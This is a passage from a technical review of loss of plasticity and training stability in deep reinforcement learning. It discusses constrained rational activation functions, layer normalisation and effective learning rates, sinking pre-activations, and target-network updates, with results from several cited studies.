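| Output at x = 1 | −1,362 | 0.015 | 0.80 |
| Output at x = 10 | 11,296 | 0.016 | −0.37 |
| Output at x = 100 | 5,051,386 | 0.004 | −0.04 |
| Slope at x = 1 | −117 | 0.0014 | 0.11 |
| Slope at x = 10 | 3,243 | −0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Slope at x = 100 | 140,025 | −0.00005 | 0.0004 |

The last rows show why a unit stops responding when its pre-activations drift away from zero. If one image gives a unit a pre-activation of 90 and another gives it 100, ReLU outputs 90 and 100, but the constrained function with weight decay outputs −0.043 and −0.038. The unit therefore passes almost the same value to the next layer for both images. The gradient that could move the pre-activations back toward zero is also about 2,600 times smaller than with ReLU. Adam can offset part of that by rescaling small gradients,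 but the unit is still almost as useless as a dead ReLU unit, because even a step that moved the pre-activation from 100 to 90 would change the output by only 0.005.

The function without weight decay is nearly flat even at x = 1, and the added term does not cause this. At x = 10, the added term contributes 625 to a denominator of about 9,400, and nearly all the rest comes from the b₂ term, because b₂ grew to 87 during training. The added term exceeds the b₂ term only when |x| is above about 37. It does dominate for the many pre-activations in this network that had drifted past 100 in either direction, but the bound is still only part of the explanation.

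### Stability in the control experiments

Surdej and colleagues tested the functions with SAC on 15 MetaWorld and 15 DeepMind Control tasks. They trained each agent for a million environment steps, with ten updates per step, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The actor and critic each had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the rational functions started as approximations of Leaky ReLU. To combine the suites, they divided DeepMind Control returns by 1,000 and took the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

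Agents with the original functions failed on MetaWorld and did not improve at all on many tasks, including Sweep. Resets did not prevent the explosions, but the constrained functions eliminated them and kept gradients small even without resets. On DeepMind Control, where rewards are smaller and explosions were rarer, the original functions did about as well as ReLU.

Across both suites, constrained functions without resets scored about the same as ReLU with resets, and constrained functions with resets scored highest. The advantage over ReLU is less clear on MetaWorld alone, where constrained functions scored slightly lower than ReLU with resets unless they also used resets.

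ReLU's output is also unbounded, yet its gradients stayed small throughout the MetaWorld runs that used resets, so an unbounded output does not by itself make gradients explode. The original rational functions were dangerous because training could change their growth from linear to cubic. The experiments show that the constraint prevents this change, but not that agents need bounded activations.

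Two further checks gave similar results. Raising the degrees to n = 5 and m = 4, as in Delfosse and colleagues' work, did not improve the constrained functions. With BroNet, a larger critic architecture, the original functions still made training on MetaWorld unstable, while the constrained ones learned slightly more slowly at first but reached the same final performance as the alternatives.

### Plasticity on reshuffled labels

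Surdej and colleagues measured plasticity with the reshuffled-label test on MNIST, using 60 tasks in sequence. Networks with constrained activation functions kept some ability to learn new labels, but lost it sooner than networks with the original functions.

The activation function's coefficients suggest how this happened. Over the sequence of tasks, the denominator coefficients grew and the numerator coefficients shrank, so the same inputs produced smaller and smaller outputs. Pre-activations also drifted outwards, into the range where the added term pushes the output towards zero. Weight decay on the activation coefficients limited both changes, and the network then performed well on all 60 tasks.

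That result weakens the case for an unavoidable trade-off, because the network with weight decay had the same bound and kept its plasticity. The experiment does show that a bounded function can drift into a flat shape that an unbounded one avoids, and that something has to stop the drift.

In control tasks, however, strong weight decay on the coefficients lowered performance in the small SAC networks and raised it slightly in BroNet. Surdej and colleagues suggest that a larger network is already expressive enough to lose little when its activation functions become less flexible. If so, the conflict may be worst in small networks.

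### Results that point the other way

A second image experiment reversed the ranking. Surdej and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each and trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 passes through each task. The constrained functions reached higher training accuracy than both ReLU and the original functions, especially on the last tasks. Because this is training accuracy, it is evidence about plasticity and not only about generalisation. The researchers advise caution because the sequence was a third as long as the MNIST one and each task had far fewer examples to fit. The tasks may have been too few and too easy for the drift to do much harm.

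Stability also depends on the setting. Surdej and colleagues tested the original functions on five Atari games with 20 seeds and found that their gradients grew with the update ratio but stayed small. They suggest this is because Atari's inputs change less during training than those of the control tasks. Reward size may also explain the difference, since large rewards started the loop on MetaWorld and Atari agents usually train on clipped rewards. Constrained functions with resets had the best average on these games, but the uncertainty was too large to establish an advantage.

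Unbounded rational functions also work well for control when the data are fixed. Tang and Townsend trained agents for three simulated walking bodies on recorded data, with no further interaction, using two algorithms and five seeds. Rational functions matched or beat the best fixed activation in five of the six combinations of body and algorithm. On the two-legged walker, one algorithm scored 84.7 with rational functions and 69.0 with ReLU, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. This setup limits two of the conditions under which overestimates grow in ordinary training. The agent cannot change its own data by changing its policy, and both algorithms discourage it from relying on actions missing from the recordings.

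### Large and small starting coefficients

The initial size of the coefficients had opposite effects on MetaWorld and on the reshuffled MNIST labels. On MetaWorld, only agents that started with large coefficients solved the tasks, while small ones led to instability and overestimation. On the reshuffled MNIST labels, networks that started with small coefficients kept their plasticity longer. There was no clear pattern on DeepMind Control.

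Although large coefficients are the ones that explode, large starting coefficients helped stability because they were large in the denominator too. At x = 1, one of the original functions with small coefficients starts at 2.31/1.40, or about 1.6, and one with large coefficients starts at 55.1/40, or about 1.4, so the two networks begin with similar outputs.

However, they may change shape at different speeds. The size of Adam's updates depends little on the size of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 40 takes much longer to double than a coefficient of 1. The function with larger coefficients would therefore be less likely to blow up during control and slower to adapt on MNIST, which matches both results. No experiment has tested this explanation.

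Surdej and colleagues instead looked to the rank of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which could not exceed 256 because they computed the kernel on batches of 256 inputs. On MetaWorld, larger starting coefficients gave a higher rank, and they suggest that this explains the better stability, because the network can change its estimates for different inputs more independently. On DeepMind Control, the rank was high for every starting coefficient size, which would explain why the size made no clear difference there. On MNIST, the rank was always 256 for the constrained functions and for the original functions with large coefficients. The original functions with small coefficients had a rank of 235 and stayed plastic longest.

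They conclude that a high rank helps control but speeds up the collapse of features in continual learning. The NTK evidence supports this only weakly. A rank of 235 is only slightly lower than 256, and if a high rank is good in one setting and bad in another, it explains little unless something else predicts which applies. NTK rank has also been a poor predictor of plasticity.

### Layer normalisation and spectral normalisation

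Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values for each input and usually makes reinforcement learning more stable. It ought to suit rational functions, since it keeps pre-activations near zero, where cubic terms are small. Instead, Surdej and colleagues saw explosions begin in environments that had not had them before, especially on MetaWorld. In a Sweep critic with layer normalisation, the second hidden layer learned

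f(x) = 65x³ + 2.4x² + 59x + 11.6

again with a denominator of 1. A pre-activation of just 2 gives an output of 659. Layer normalisation limited what went into the function, but nothing limited what came out. On DeepMind Control, it made the original functions with resets significantly worse and left the constrained ones unchanged. The paper is not entirely consistent here, because an appendix reports that layer normalisation combined with resets reduced instability on MetaWorld.

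Tang and Townsend suggest that the combination is difficult because many settings of the parameters describe the same function, which makes optimisation harder. Normalisation layers usually have a trainable scale and shift, and the coefficients of a rational function can cancel them out. If the scale doubles, for example, halving a₁ and b₁, quartering a₂ and b₂, and dividing a₃ by eight leaves the output unchanged. The constrained version breaks this equivalence because its added term has no coefficient to adjust, which may partly explain why layer normalisation affected it less.

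Their image experiments partly agree. Adding group normalisation, a related method, to a small CIFAR-10 classifier lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 88.1% with one rational activation and from 89.2% to 88.3% with ReLU. In an image transformer with its normalisation layers removed, training diverged with ReLU and another fixed activation, but it succeeded with the rational activation, which is trainable and unbounded, and reached 61.2% accuracy on a set of small photographs.

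Surdej and colleagues got better results in the control experiments by applying spectral normalisation to the weights of the actor and the critic. This method divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, so the layer cannot stretch any input by more than a fixed factor. Without resets, the constrained functions then outperformed both ReLU and the original functions on MetaWorld and DeepMind Control. With resets, they did best on MetaWorld and stayed competitive on DeepMind Control. Applying the same method to the outputs of the activation functions slowed or stopped learning. The researchers think this removes the variation in output that makes trainable functions useful.

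### Flat regions and recovery

Other work has looked for activation shapes that preserve plasticity. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) tested how well units recover after being pushed into a flat region of the activation function. They trained a small image network on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks, and every ten epochs they multiplied all the network's pre-activations by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch. They counted a unit as saturated if its slope was below 0.001.

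Networks with tanh or sigmoid, which are both flat on both sides, failed to recover in about half the runs. (Sigmoid is S-shaped like tanh, with outputs between 0 and 1.) Variants of Leaky ReLU, which are flat on neither side, failed in about 13%. Across the functions tested, the failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 with what Lillo and Cheney call the dead-band width, the share of the range from −100 to 100 where the slope is below 0.001. This width can be computed in advance and is 50% for ReLU and about 96% for tanh.

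The same calculation for the two constrained functions in the table above gives about 99% without weight decay and 38% with it. This fits the MNIST result, where only the network without weight decay lost plasticity. Lillo and Cheney left constrained rational functions out of their experiments because Surdej and colleagues had reported that these functions reduce plasticity. But with weight decay their dead band is narrower than ReLU's, so they may be worth testing.

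Activation functions without flat regions can still train poorly. Lillo and Cheney varied the slope of Leaky ReLU for negative inputs and found that accuracy was highest with slopes between about 0.6 and 0.9. Lower slopes left more units inactive. Slopes near 1 left few units inactive, but accuracy fell and the curvature of the loss rose sharply at times, a sign of unstable optimisation. They measured accuracy across all the tasks seen so far, so it reflects both plasticity and retention.

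The Randomized Smooth-Leaky activation function bends gradually around zero and draws its negative slope at random during training. On random MNIST labels it averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 92% for unbounded rational functions, 80% for sigmoid, 63% for tanh and 20% for ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh, which are bounded, beat ReLU here even though ReLU is unbounded, because ReLU units can die completely. On pairs of ImageNet classes, ReLU averaged 74%, ahead of tanh at 71% and sigmoid at 64%, while Randomized Smooth-Leaky reached 86%.

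### Designs that stay close to linear or add new parts

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, used randomness to remove ReLU's flat region. During training, each unit acts as a normal ReLU with probability p. Otherwise it passes negative values through and sets positive ones to zero. At test time, the unit uses the average of the two functions, multiplying positive inputs by p and negative ones by 1 − p. Setting p to 1 gives ReLU, and setting it to 0.5 gives a linear function. For values of p in between, every pre-activation has some chance of a slope of 1, so no unit is permanently dead.

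The motivation is that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Park and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer network, their method adds an implicit penalty on the difference between the network's output and that of a linear network with the same weights. For layers of n units, the penalty has a strength of at least

4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

At p = 0.9 this is about 0.56/n, and at p = 0.99 it is only 0.04/n. A value of p close to 0.5 would remove most of the non-linearity that the network needs, so the method trades expressivity for plasticity. It also leaves the output unbounded.

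In tests with two optimisers, the method kept accuracy high on both permuted images and random labels. DQN also learned significantly faster with it than with ReLU on 17 Atari games, when trained at one update per step, four times DQN's usual rate. Rational functions did not explode on Atari either, so the Atari results do not show that the method would remain stable on MetaWorld.

*Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a smooth relative of ReLU and adds several wavelets, small ripples that fade to zero on both sides. When the training loss stops improving, the method adds new wavelets with an initial weight of zero, so they have no effect until training changes their weights. On later tasks, a penalty discourages changes to the heights of the old wavelets, but their positions and widths can still change.

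Zhang and colleagues argue that rational functions and other unconstrained trainable activations cause forgetting, because training on a new task freely changes shapes that old tasks depend on. Their penalty therefore protects retention, whereas the constraint used by Surdej and colleagues protects training stability. For stability, Zhang and colleagues rely on batch normalisation after the activation function, because the sum of many wavelets can become large. This limits the function's output directly, which layer normalisation before the function could not do for the Sweep critic.

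### Both properties in one continual run

Surdej and colleagues measured stability on control tasks and plasticity on labelled images, with a different loss for each. They did not measure both in a single reinforcement learning run with changing tasks. In such a run, an agent might benefit more from the constraint's stability than it would lose in plasticity, or the drift seen on MNIST might not occur.

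Lillo and Cheney came closer to such a test, although with fixed activation functions and unconstrained rational ones. They trained a single agent on four simulated bodies in turn and repeated the cycle three times, with a million steps per body each time. The agent used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Average returns over five seeds included:

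| Activation | Half-cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2,113 | 1,769 | 336 | 342 |
| Tanh | 1,896 | 235 | 110 | 195 |
| ReLU | 731 | 1,042 | −6,004 | about −1,000,000 |
| Rational, unconstrained | 1,526 | 1,083 | 175 | about −61,000 |
| Randomized Smooth-Leaky | 3,222 | 2,791 | 187 | about −600,000 |

The huge negative returns come from runs where the physics simulation broke down. Sigmoid avoided this on the humanoid but scored about a third less than Randomized Smooth-Leaky on the half-cheetah and the ant. Lillo and Cheney attribute both results to its bounded output, which prevents divergence but also limits how much the agent can learn. The same trade-off appears here in a single agent that had to be stable and keep adapting.

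The rest of the data make that explanation less certain. Sigmoid is bounded, yet it had the highest return of any function on the hopper and beat ReLU, the most common unbounded function, on every body. Five of the 17 functions tested kept the humanoid's returns positive. Three have bounded outputs, but the other two, CELU and SELU, are bounded only for negative inputs, so a full bound was not necessary for stability.

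The returns also do not isolate plasticity, because Lillo and Cheney did not give the agents a separate probe task. Their summary "plasticity score" counts a failed simulation as zero, so it reflects stability as well as the ability to learn. Randomized Smooth-Leaky had the highest score at 0.39, followed by sigmoid at 0.33. ReLU scored 0.16.

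## Normalisation layers and the shrinking effective learning rate

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to zero mean and unit variance for each example. This limits the input to each unit, whereas a bounded activation function limits the output. Layer normalisation stabilises training and gives dead units a way to recover. It also makes the speed of learning depend on the size of the weights, so a network whose weights keep growing learns more and more slowly.

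### How layer normalisation stabilises training

*Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) gives the simplest form of the formula, for a layer with n values:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the n values and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Values of 20, 40, 60 and 80 become the same four numbers. Most versions then multiply each result by a trainable scale and add a trainable shift.

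The squares of the n normalised values add up to n, so none of them can exceed √n. In a layer of 256 units the limit is 16, no matter how large the weights become or how the agent's data change. A trainable scale or shift can push values past this limit. The limit also applies only before the activation function, which is why it did not stop rational functions from exploding.

The two-state example, where B's gradient was twice as long as A's, shows how this helps a critic. Suppose instead that the critic's output is a weighted sum of features, and that the feature vector has the same length in both states. Updating the output weights on A then cannot move B's estimate further than A's. With γ = 0.9, the target moves at most 90% as far as A's estimate, so the error shrinks. This argument covers only the output weights, and it is exact only if normalisation comes after the activation function.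 Agents more often normalise before it, which limits the feature vector's length but does not make it the same in every state.

Normalisation also stops instability from spreading between layers. In a ReLU network without normalisation or bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies the gradients for every other layer by ten. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that when a normalised layer's weights grow, the other layers' gradients stay the same.

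### How dead units recover

A dead ReLU unit normally receives no gradient. But if normalisation comes before the ReLU, the unit's pre-activation still affects the number that divides every value in the layer. It therefore affects the outputs of the live units and can receive gradient through them.

Take two units with pre-activations of 3 and −4, and leave out the subtraction of the mean. The pair has length 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and −0.8, and ReLU outputs 0.6 and 0. If the second pre-activation rises to −3, the length falls to 4.24 and the first unit's output rises to 0.71. In general, the derivative of live unit j's output with respect to unit i's pre-activation is

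−φ′ × hᵢhⱼ / ‖h‖³

where h is the list of pre-activations, ‖h‖ is its length and φ′ is the slope of the activation function at unit j. In the example it is 12/125, or about 0.1.

In a wide layer this gradient is much smaller than the one a live unit receives. Adam compensates by rescaling small gradients, so the dead unit's weights still move by a normal amount. They may not move in the right direction, but the unit has a chance of becoming active again. Lyle and colleagues simulated this with random gradients. Normalisation only slowed the accumulation of dead units under plain gradient descent, but with an optimiser that rescales gradients, the number of dead units no longer rose steadily. Normalising after the ReLU does not help, because the gradient still has to pass through the flat part of the function.

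### Why gradients shrink as weights grow

Normalisation cancels any overall rescaling of the weights that feed into it. If f is the network's output and w those weights, then f(cw) = f(w) for any positive c. This property is scale invariance. It means that a step of length c from the weights cw has the same effect as a step of length 1 from w. The output is therefore c times less sensitive to each unit of movement:

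∇f(cw) = (1/c) × ∇f(w)

The effective learning rate is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights it changes. The table shows how it changes when the weight norm grows tenfold, with a learning rate of 0.01 and an initial gradient of length 1. A normalised step has a length that does not depend on the length of the gradient.

| | Norm 1 | Norm 10, plain gradient step | Norm 10, normalised step |
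|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step length | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Step relative to weights | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

If the norm of the weights grows tenfold, plain gradient steps also become ten times shorter, so the effective learning rate falls 100-fold. Normalised steps keep the same length, so with them the effective rate falls only 10-fold. For learning rate η and weights w, the effective rate is η/‖w‖² with plain gradient steps and η/‖w‖ with normalised steps. Adam is closer to normalised steps because it rescales gradients.

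Scale invariance also tends to make the weights grow. Moving the weights along their own direction only rescales them, which does not change the output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles to the weights increases their norm. With a starting norm of 1 and steps of length 0.01, each step adds 0.0001 to the squared norm. The norm reaches 1.41 after 10,000 steps and 10 after about 990,000. Real optimisers do not step exactly at right angles, so these figures are only a guide.

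Without normalisation, larger weights tend to produce larger gradients and eventually divergence. Normalisation makes gradients shrink as the weights grow, so training slows down instead. Lyle and colleagues consider this slowdown preferable because a network can recover from it more easily than from divergence.

### Five hundred relabellings of CIFAR-10

To see how far the slowdown can go, Lyle and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, with and without layer normalisation, to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, and redrew the labels 500 times. In both versions, the weight norm grew and performance on later tasks fell. The gradients of the outputs grew to unstable values without normalisation and shrank sharply with it.

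They then repeated the normalised run with one change. After every task, they rescaled the weights to their initial norm without changing their direction. The network went on learning new labels as well as a freshly initialised one, even after hundreds of tasks.

That result makes the slowdown an unusual kind of plasticity loss. It builds up over training, and a probe would measure it as a decline, but the weights' direction, which holds everything the network has learned, was as good a starting point as a random one. Multiplying each layer's weights by a single number removed the slowdown without changing the network's outputs. In this respect, the network is more like one whose learning rate is too small than one with dead units.

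### Normalize-and-Project

Lyle and colleagues turned this into a general training method, Normalize-and-Project:

1. Add layer normalisation before every activation function that lacks it, and remove the layers' constants, which the trainable shifts make redundant.
2. Record the initial norm of each layer's weights.
3. Make an ordinary optimiser update.
4. Multiply each layer's weights by the initial norm divided by the current norm, then continue training.

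The last step is the projection, which need not follow every update. With Rainbow, projecting every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as projecting after each step. The projection removes only the change in the weights' length, so it keeps the update's change in direction. For example, if the weights are (1, 0) and the update adds (0, 0.1), projection rescales the result to about (0.995, 0.0995), which points in the same direction as (1, 0.1).

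The trainable scales and shifts can also drift. The method can rescale them jointly, weakly regularise them towards their initial values, or leave them unconstrained in short runs. Removing the shifts improved performance in several Atari games.

To check that weight growth acts like a learning rate schedule, the team trained two normalised networks on the same data from the same starting point, and projected the weights of only one. When they lowered the projected network's learning rate in each layer to match the other network's effective rate, the two followed identical paths, as they mathematically must. When they used a single adjustment for the whole network instead, a small gap remained between the two.

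The constraint does little harm to performance when the task stays the same. Accuracy on ImageNet was 77.3% with the full method and 77.1% without it, and a language model with 400 million parameters predicted 45.7% of tokens correctly with it and 44.8% without it. On 200 relabellings of CIFAR-10, the method improved nearly every other plasticity remedy combined with it, and the differences between those remedies mostly disappeared. The exception was ReDo, which resets dormant units and was designed for networks without normalisation.

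*SingularClip* (2026) lists two other ways to limit the decline in the effective learning rate: weight decay, and a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values.

### The decay that helps on Atari

Results on Atari suggest that the shrinking effective learning rate is not only a defect, even in reinforcement learning, where data and targets keep changing. Lyle and colleagues held the effective rate constant in a Rainbow agent by adding layer normalisation, projecting the weights and using a constant learning rate. This agent frequently scored worse than the same agent with unconstrained weights, and in some games it failed to improve at all.

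They fixed this by explicitly decaying the learning rate linearly from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. Adam's effective rate would fall by roughly as much if the weight norm grew 60-fold, and they chose this schedule to approximate the average weight growth across games. On all 57 games, with four seeds each, Normalize-and-Project with this schedule beat standard Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation, and Normalize-and-Project with a constant rate.

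The team also tested four decay durations on every third game in alphabetical order, and finishing the decay halfway through training worked best. Fast decays brought quick progress and then a plateau. A decay spread over the whole run gave slow progress at first, often followed by a sharp improvement near the end. When the team moved the end of the schedule, the improvement often moved with it, which suggests that the agent could master some part of the game only once its learning rate was low enough.

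One plausible reason is that good play can depend on small differences in value. Large updates keep reversing the critic's ranking of two actions with nearly equal values, while smaller updates let the ranking settle in favour of the better action.

Some of layer normalisation's benefit on Atari probably came from the hidden decay in the effective learning rate, because much of the benefit disappeared when the weights could no longer grow. The usual explanations, such as less overestimation and better-behaved gradients, should not depend on weight growth. Lyle and colleagues think this also explains why weight decay often harms value-based agents, since it keeps the effective rate too high for them to learn finer distinctions. A falling effective rate therefore helps a network finish learning its current task, although it slows learning on later ones.

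### Ten games in sequence

A schedule that restarts with each task can in principle provide both benefits. Lyle and colleagues tested this by training one agent on ten Atari games in turn, for 20 million frames each, and repeating the cycle. Each time the game changed, they reset the optimiser and restarted the learning rate schedule, but kept the weights.

On the second visit to each game, the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as a freshly initialised network. Standard Rainbow did much worse, with or without layer normalisation. Every agent restarted its learning rate on the same schedule, so the restarts alone were not enough. When an agent's layers are normalised but its weights are unconstrained, restarting the learning rate does not restore the effective rate, because the weights are still large.

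However, the experimenters told the agents when the game changed, and changes in real problems are rarely signalled so clearly. Even within a single game, an agent that discovers a much better strategy after the decay ends must learn its consequences at about a sixtieth of the original rate. The team suggest adaptive schedules as future work.

### Earlier evidence in favour of normalisation

Normalisation looked like one of the best ways to protect plasticity before this side effect received much attention. In 2023 Lyle and colleagues tested resetting the last layer, shrinking and randomly perturbing the weights, weight decay and layer normalisation, among other remedies, on DQN agents whose observations were MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Layer normalisation was among the most effective, along with training the network to predict a distribution over possible values instead of a single number.

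They then added layer normalisation to Double DQN on 57 Atari games, and scores improved across the benchmark without further tuning. They cautioned that they could not attribute the improvement to better plasticity. The hidden decay in the effective learning rate, which was found later, is another possible explanation.

The small-scale results may differ from the later ones because of the length of training. The 2023 agents trained for 100,000 steps in total, about as long as a single task in the 2024 comparison over 200 relabellings. Their weights had much less time to grow, so normalisation could help them without reducing their effective learning rate much.

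### Sinking pre-activations

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) studied another way that units stop learning, first in networks without normalisation. A trained network's output weights fit its current labels, so a unit that is active for images labelled "cat" tends to have a positive weight towards "cat". When the labels change, that activity supports a wrong answer, and gradient descent lowers the unit's preactivation. In a simplified model, this downward push is proportional to the unit's output multiplied by the slope of its activation function. With ReLU this product is never negative, so this part of the gradient cannot raise a preactivation that has fallen.

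Changing a unit's weights to lower its pre-activation for one image usually lowers it for the others too, because pixel values and ReLU outputs are never negative. Lowering the unit's bias has the same effect. After enough changes of task, many units have pre-activations far below zero, where ReLU is flat.

Nakatsuka and Kubo tested this by centring, which subtracts the average from each layer's inputs. On 200 sets of random CIFAR-10 labels, a network with centring alone averaged 63% accuracy over the last 20 tasks. When they also restrained the biases, it averaged 99%. On 500 pairs of ImageNet classes, an unmodified network's accuracy fell from 82% to 55%, but centring removed the loss of plasticity whether or not they restrained the biases.

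They also tested directly whether the lost slopes slow learning, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation with dead units. They took a network that had trained on 490 ImageNet tasks and kept its weights and outputs, but computed its gradients with the slopes from the same network after ten tasks. Accuracy on the next task rose by 15.7 points. Giving the early network the later slopes lowered its accuracy by 21.2 points.

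The mechanism does not explain every case. When the tasks alternated between five real CIFAR-100 classes and one class, the network with centring and restrained biases scored 6 to 12 points lower on the harder tasks than an unmodified network.

### Normalised networks that still lost plasticity

Layer normalisation does not prevent units from sinking, because it normalises across the units in a layer separately for each input. One unit can be below average for every input as long as other units are above average. Batch normalisation instead normalises each unit across a batch of inputs, so a unit can stay negative for the whole batch only if its trainable shift pushes it down.

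Nakatsuka and Kubo trained networks of both kinds on 500 ImageNet tasks and on 500 tasks made from MNIST by shuffling the pixels. They measured accuracy on each batch before training on it, and compared the result late in the sequence with that of a freshly initialised network of the same design. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points, at a learning rate of 0.001 with ten seeds:

| Network | ImageNet pairs | Shuffled MNIST |
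|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 28.2 | 8.1 |
| Layer normalisation | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Layer normalisation, centring | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Layer normalisation, centring, no shifts or biases | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Batch normalisation | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Batch normalisation, no shifts | 12.9 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, the layer-normalised network fits the sinking account. About 84% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead by the end, and centring removed nearly all of the shortfall. Nakatsuka and Kubo wrongly predicted that centring alone would not be enough, since the shifts and biases could still push units down.

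The other results need a different explanation. On shuffled MNIST, removing the shifts and biases as well as centring left no dead units in the last hidden layer but did not reduce the shortfall. Batch-normalised networks lost plasticity on ImageNet with no dead units in that layer, and fixing their shifts at zero made this worse. Nakatsuka and Kubo did not investigate the cause. A shrinking effective learning rate is an obvious candidate, and restoring the weight norm between tasks would be a simple test.

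Lowering the learning rate did not fix the problem with layer normalisation either. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the network without normalisation did 4.1 points better than a fresh one on ImageNet, while the layer-normalised network still did 16.8 points worse. These networks were small, were trained only with Adam, and applied layer normalisation only before the activation function, so other setups may do better.

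### Normalisation with a weight penalty

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, had better results with batch normalisation on ImageNet pairs when they combined it with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Accuracy stayed high throughout the sequence. The penalty may explain why their results differed from Nakatsuka and Kubo's, since it limits the weight growth that lowers the effective learning rate, but the two teams also used different networks and training.

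Robine and colleagues tracked each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which its pre-activation is positive. A rate near 0% indicates a dead unit, and a rate near 100% indicates a linear one. Their method, load balancing, adds an adjustable offset to each pre-activation. After each batch, the offset rises by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below 49% and falls by 0.001 if it is above 51%. This directly counteracts sinking without resetting any weights. Adding load balancing to batch normalisation and the L2 penalty improved ReLU's accuracy on ImageNet pairs by about one point.

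In Rainbow, most units had very low firing rates, and layer normalisation raised them only partly. With load balancing added, the agent scored highest in four of six Atari games and tied for highest in the other two. Load balancing helped in *DemonAttack*, where firing rates had stayed low despite layer normalisation, but not in *BattleZone*, where layer normalisation had already raised them. This pattern suggests that low firing rates limited the agent in some games, although the scores do not separate plasticity from other influences on performance.

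The same study also warns against using weight norm as a measure of plasticity. When the network had to learn a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, the methods that left the largest number of units dormant ended with the smallest weights. Dormant units receive little or no gradient to counteract weight decay, so their weights shrink. Small weights can therefore indicate either a healthy effective learning rate or a network whose units are mostly dormant.

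### Normalisation in streaming reinforcement learning

A streaming agent learns from each transition once, as it arrives, without a replay buffer or batches. A single unusual transition can therefore cause a very large update, and instability is usually a more urgent problem than loss of plasticity.

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much these agents depend on layer normalisation by removing it. The average return of StreamAC, an established streaming actor-critic, fell from 4,920 to 651 on a simulated humanoid and by between 45% and 65% on three other bodies. StreamAC therefore needs layer normalisation to learn these tasks well, as well as to keep training stable.

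Their own method chooses the step size from the change it should produce in the output. For a value estimate V, the simplest version uses

α = η / ‖∇V‖²

which moves the estimate by a fraction η of its error. If the estimate is 5, the target 6.4 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is about 5.14, whatever the size of the gradient. The resulting agent scored 6,227 on the humanoid with layer normalisation and 2,776 without it, so it depended on normalisation less than StreamAC did, but still substantially.

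This rule could also counteract the shrinking effective rate. If the weights of a fully scale-invariant network grow tenfold, the gradient shrinks tenfold and the rule makes α 100 times larger, which exactly cancels the decay. A critic's output layer is usually not scale-invariant, so its gradient does not shrink in the same way and the rule would only partly cancel the decay. Sharifnassab and colleagues did not test the rule for plasticity over a long sequence of tasks.

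Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested adaptation to a sudden change. They pre-trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, let it continue learning from the stream for 500,000 steps, then changed its body, floor or goal and gave it 1.5 million steps to adapt. With an optimiser that caps the size of each step, the success rates over five seeds were:

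| Change | Best, no normalisation | Best, layer normalisation | Average, no normalisation | Average, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal moved | 66% | 85% | 18% | 44% |
| Slippery floor | 37% | 68% | 10% | 28% |
| One leg disabled | 97% | 86% | 75% | 54% |

Layer normalisation helped with two of the changes and hurt with the third. The comparison is imperfect because the normalised agent needed its own pre-training and so started from different weights. When the goal moved or the floor became slippery, success also fluctuated more between evaluations with normalisation, although a success rate near zero cannot fluctuate much.

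The team also trained a robot arm to push a cube to a goal and then moved the goal. Layer normalisation raised the best success rate from 50% to 78%, but the average was 23% with or without it. Both agents adapted at first and then declined to about 20%.

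## Target networks and out-of-date targets

Normalisation layers restrain the values inside a network, while a target network slows changes in the training targets. The target network is a delayed copy of the critic, used to compute those targets. Training updates the original critic, known as the online network. The delay steadies training, but it also means that the agent learns from out-of-date estimates.

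### Copying and averaging

DQN uses hard updates. It copies all the online weights into the target network every K updates and leaves the copy unchanged in between. SAC normally uses soft updates, which move the copy slightly after every update:

target weights ← τ × online weights + (1 − τ) × target weights

A common value for τ is 0.005. Each update then keeps 99.5% of the old target weights, so a share of 0.995ⁿ remains after n updates. That share falls to half after about 138 updates and to a tenth after about 460.

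This lag depends on the number of updates, not environment steps. With one update per step, 138 updates take 138 steps, but at an update-to-data ratio of 20 they take about 7. Raising the ratio without lowering τ therefore gives the agent far fewer environment steps to collect corrective data before an overestimate enters its targets.

The best lag also varies with the task. In *t-Soft Update of Target Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kobayashi and Ilboudo used a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, and got similar results from a full copy every three updates and from soft updates with τ near 0.5. Both settings update the target network far faster than τ = 0.005 does. When they applied soft updates less often than once per training update, learning slowed noticeably.

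### How the delay interrupts the feedback

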